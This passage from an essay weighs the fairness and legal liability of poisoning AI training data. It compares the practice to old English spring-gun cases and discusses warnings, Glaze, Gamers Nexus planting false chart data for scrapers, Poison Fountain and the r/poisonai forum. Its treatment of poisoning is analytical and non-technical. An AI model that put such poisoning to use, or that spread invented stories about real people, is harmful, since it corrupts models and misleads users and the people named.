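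Two English cases about spring guns, which fired when someone touched a hidden wire, suggest how much a warning might matter. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), the court refused damages to a trespasser who had known there were guns in the wood. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the owner of a tulip garden had set a gun to catch a thief but had not put up a notice. The gun shot a young man who had climbed the wall to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen, and the court made the owner pay damages. By then Parliament had banned most spring guns, even where there was a warning.

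A ruined model is much less serious than a gunshot wound, so a court might allow an artist more freedom than it allowed the gardener. But the same reasoning applies. A developer that reads a clear notice and trains on the pictures anyway has accepted some of the risk, while one that had no notice can argue that the artist set a trap.

A warning also helps to show what the artist wants. An artist who only wants developers to leave her pictures alone loses nothing if the warning turns them away, while someone who hopes to damage a model has a reason not to give one. The economic argument for poisoning also depends on publicity, because companies won't buy licences to avoid a danger they don't know about.

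Some creators poison their work openly. Gamers Nexus, which reviews computer hardware, has started hiding false data in its charts so that bots collect biscuit recipes instead of frame rates, according to a user's summary on Wykop, *Czas zatruć AI. Gamers Nexus zastawia pułapki na boty kradnące ich dane*. The channel's followers therefore know not to give its charts to a chatbot.

It is hard in practice to get the warning to the right people. A developer who works from a list of image addresses, such as LAION-400M, may never see a notice on the artist's home page. The artist could also put the warning in robots.txt and in the caption or image file, but a fan who reposts the picture might leave it out. Even a warning that reaches the developer would not reach the people who later use the model.

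### Other people's pages

Many artists post their work on sites they don't own, such as DeviantArt and ArtStation. That makes little difference if the site allows altered pictures, because it invited the artist to show her work and visitors still see roughly what she painted. Posting poisoned comments under someone else's article would be different, because she wouldn't be protecting her own work and the site's owner would have to remove them.

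Poison Fountain is unusual because the code on the website owner's page comes from strangers. An owner who adds the link may not know what it will supply next month, whereas an artist who uses Glaze can look at the result before she publishes it.

Reddit has decided to allow r/poisonai, so the forum's members have the site owner's permission to post there. A spokesperson told AdNews that the forum is "clearly satire" and so wouldn't generally count as misleading under the company's rules. But the members' complaint about scraping is weaker because Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to its posts since 2024, which gives those companies permission to use them. If members object to that use, their dispute is partly with Reddit.

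The host's permission also doesn't cover the people in the stories. Readers of the forum know that Trump didn't die of rabies, and anyone else could quickly find out. If the members invented a similar story about the surgeon in the newspaper example, her patients might see only the chatbot's summary and not realize the story was a joke.
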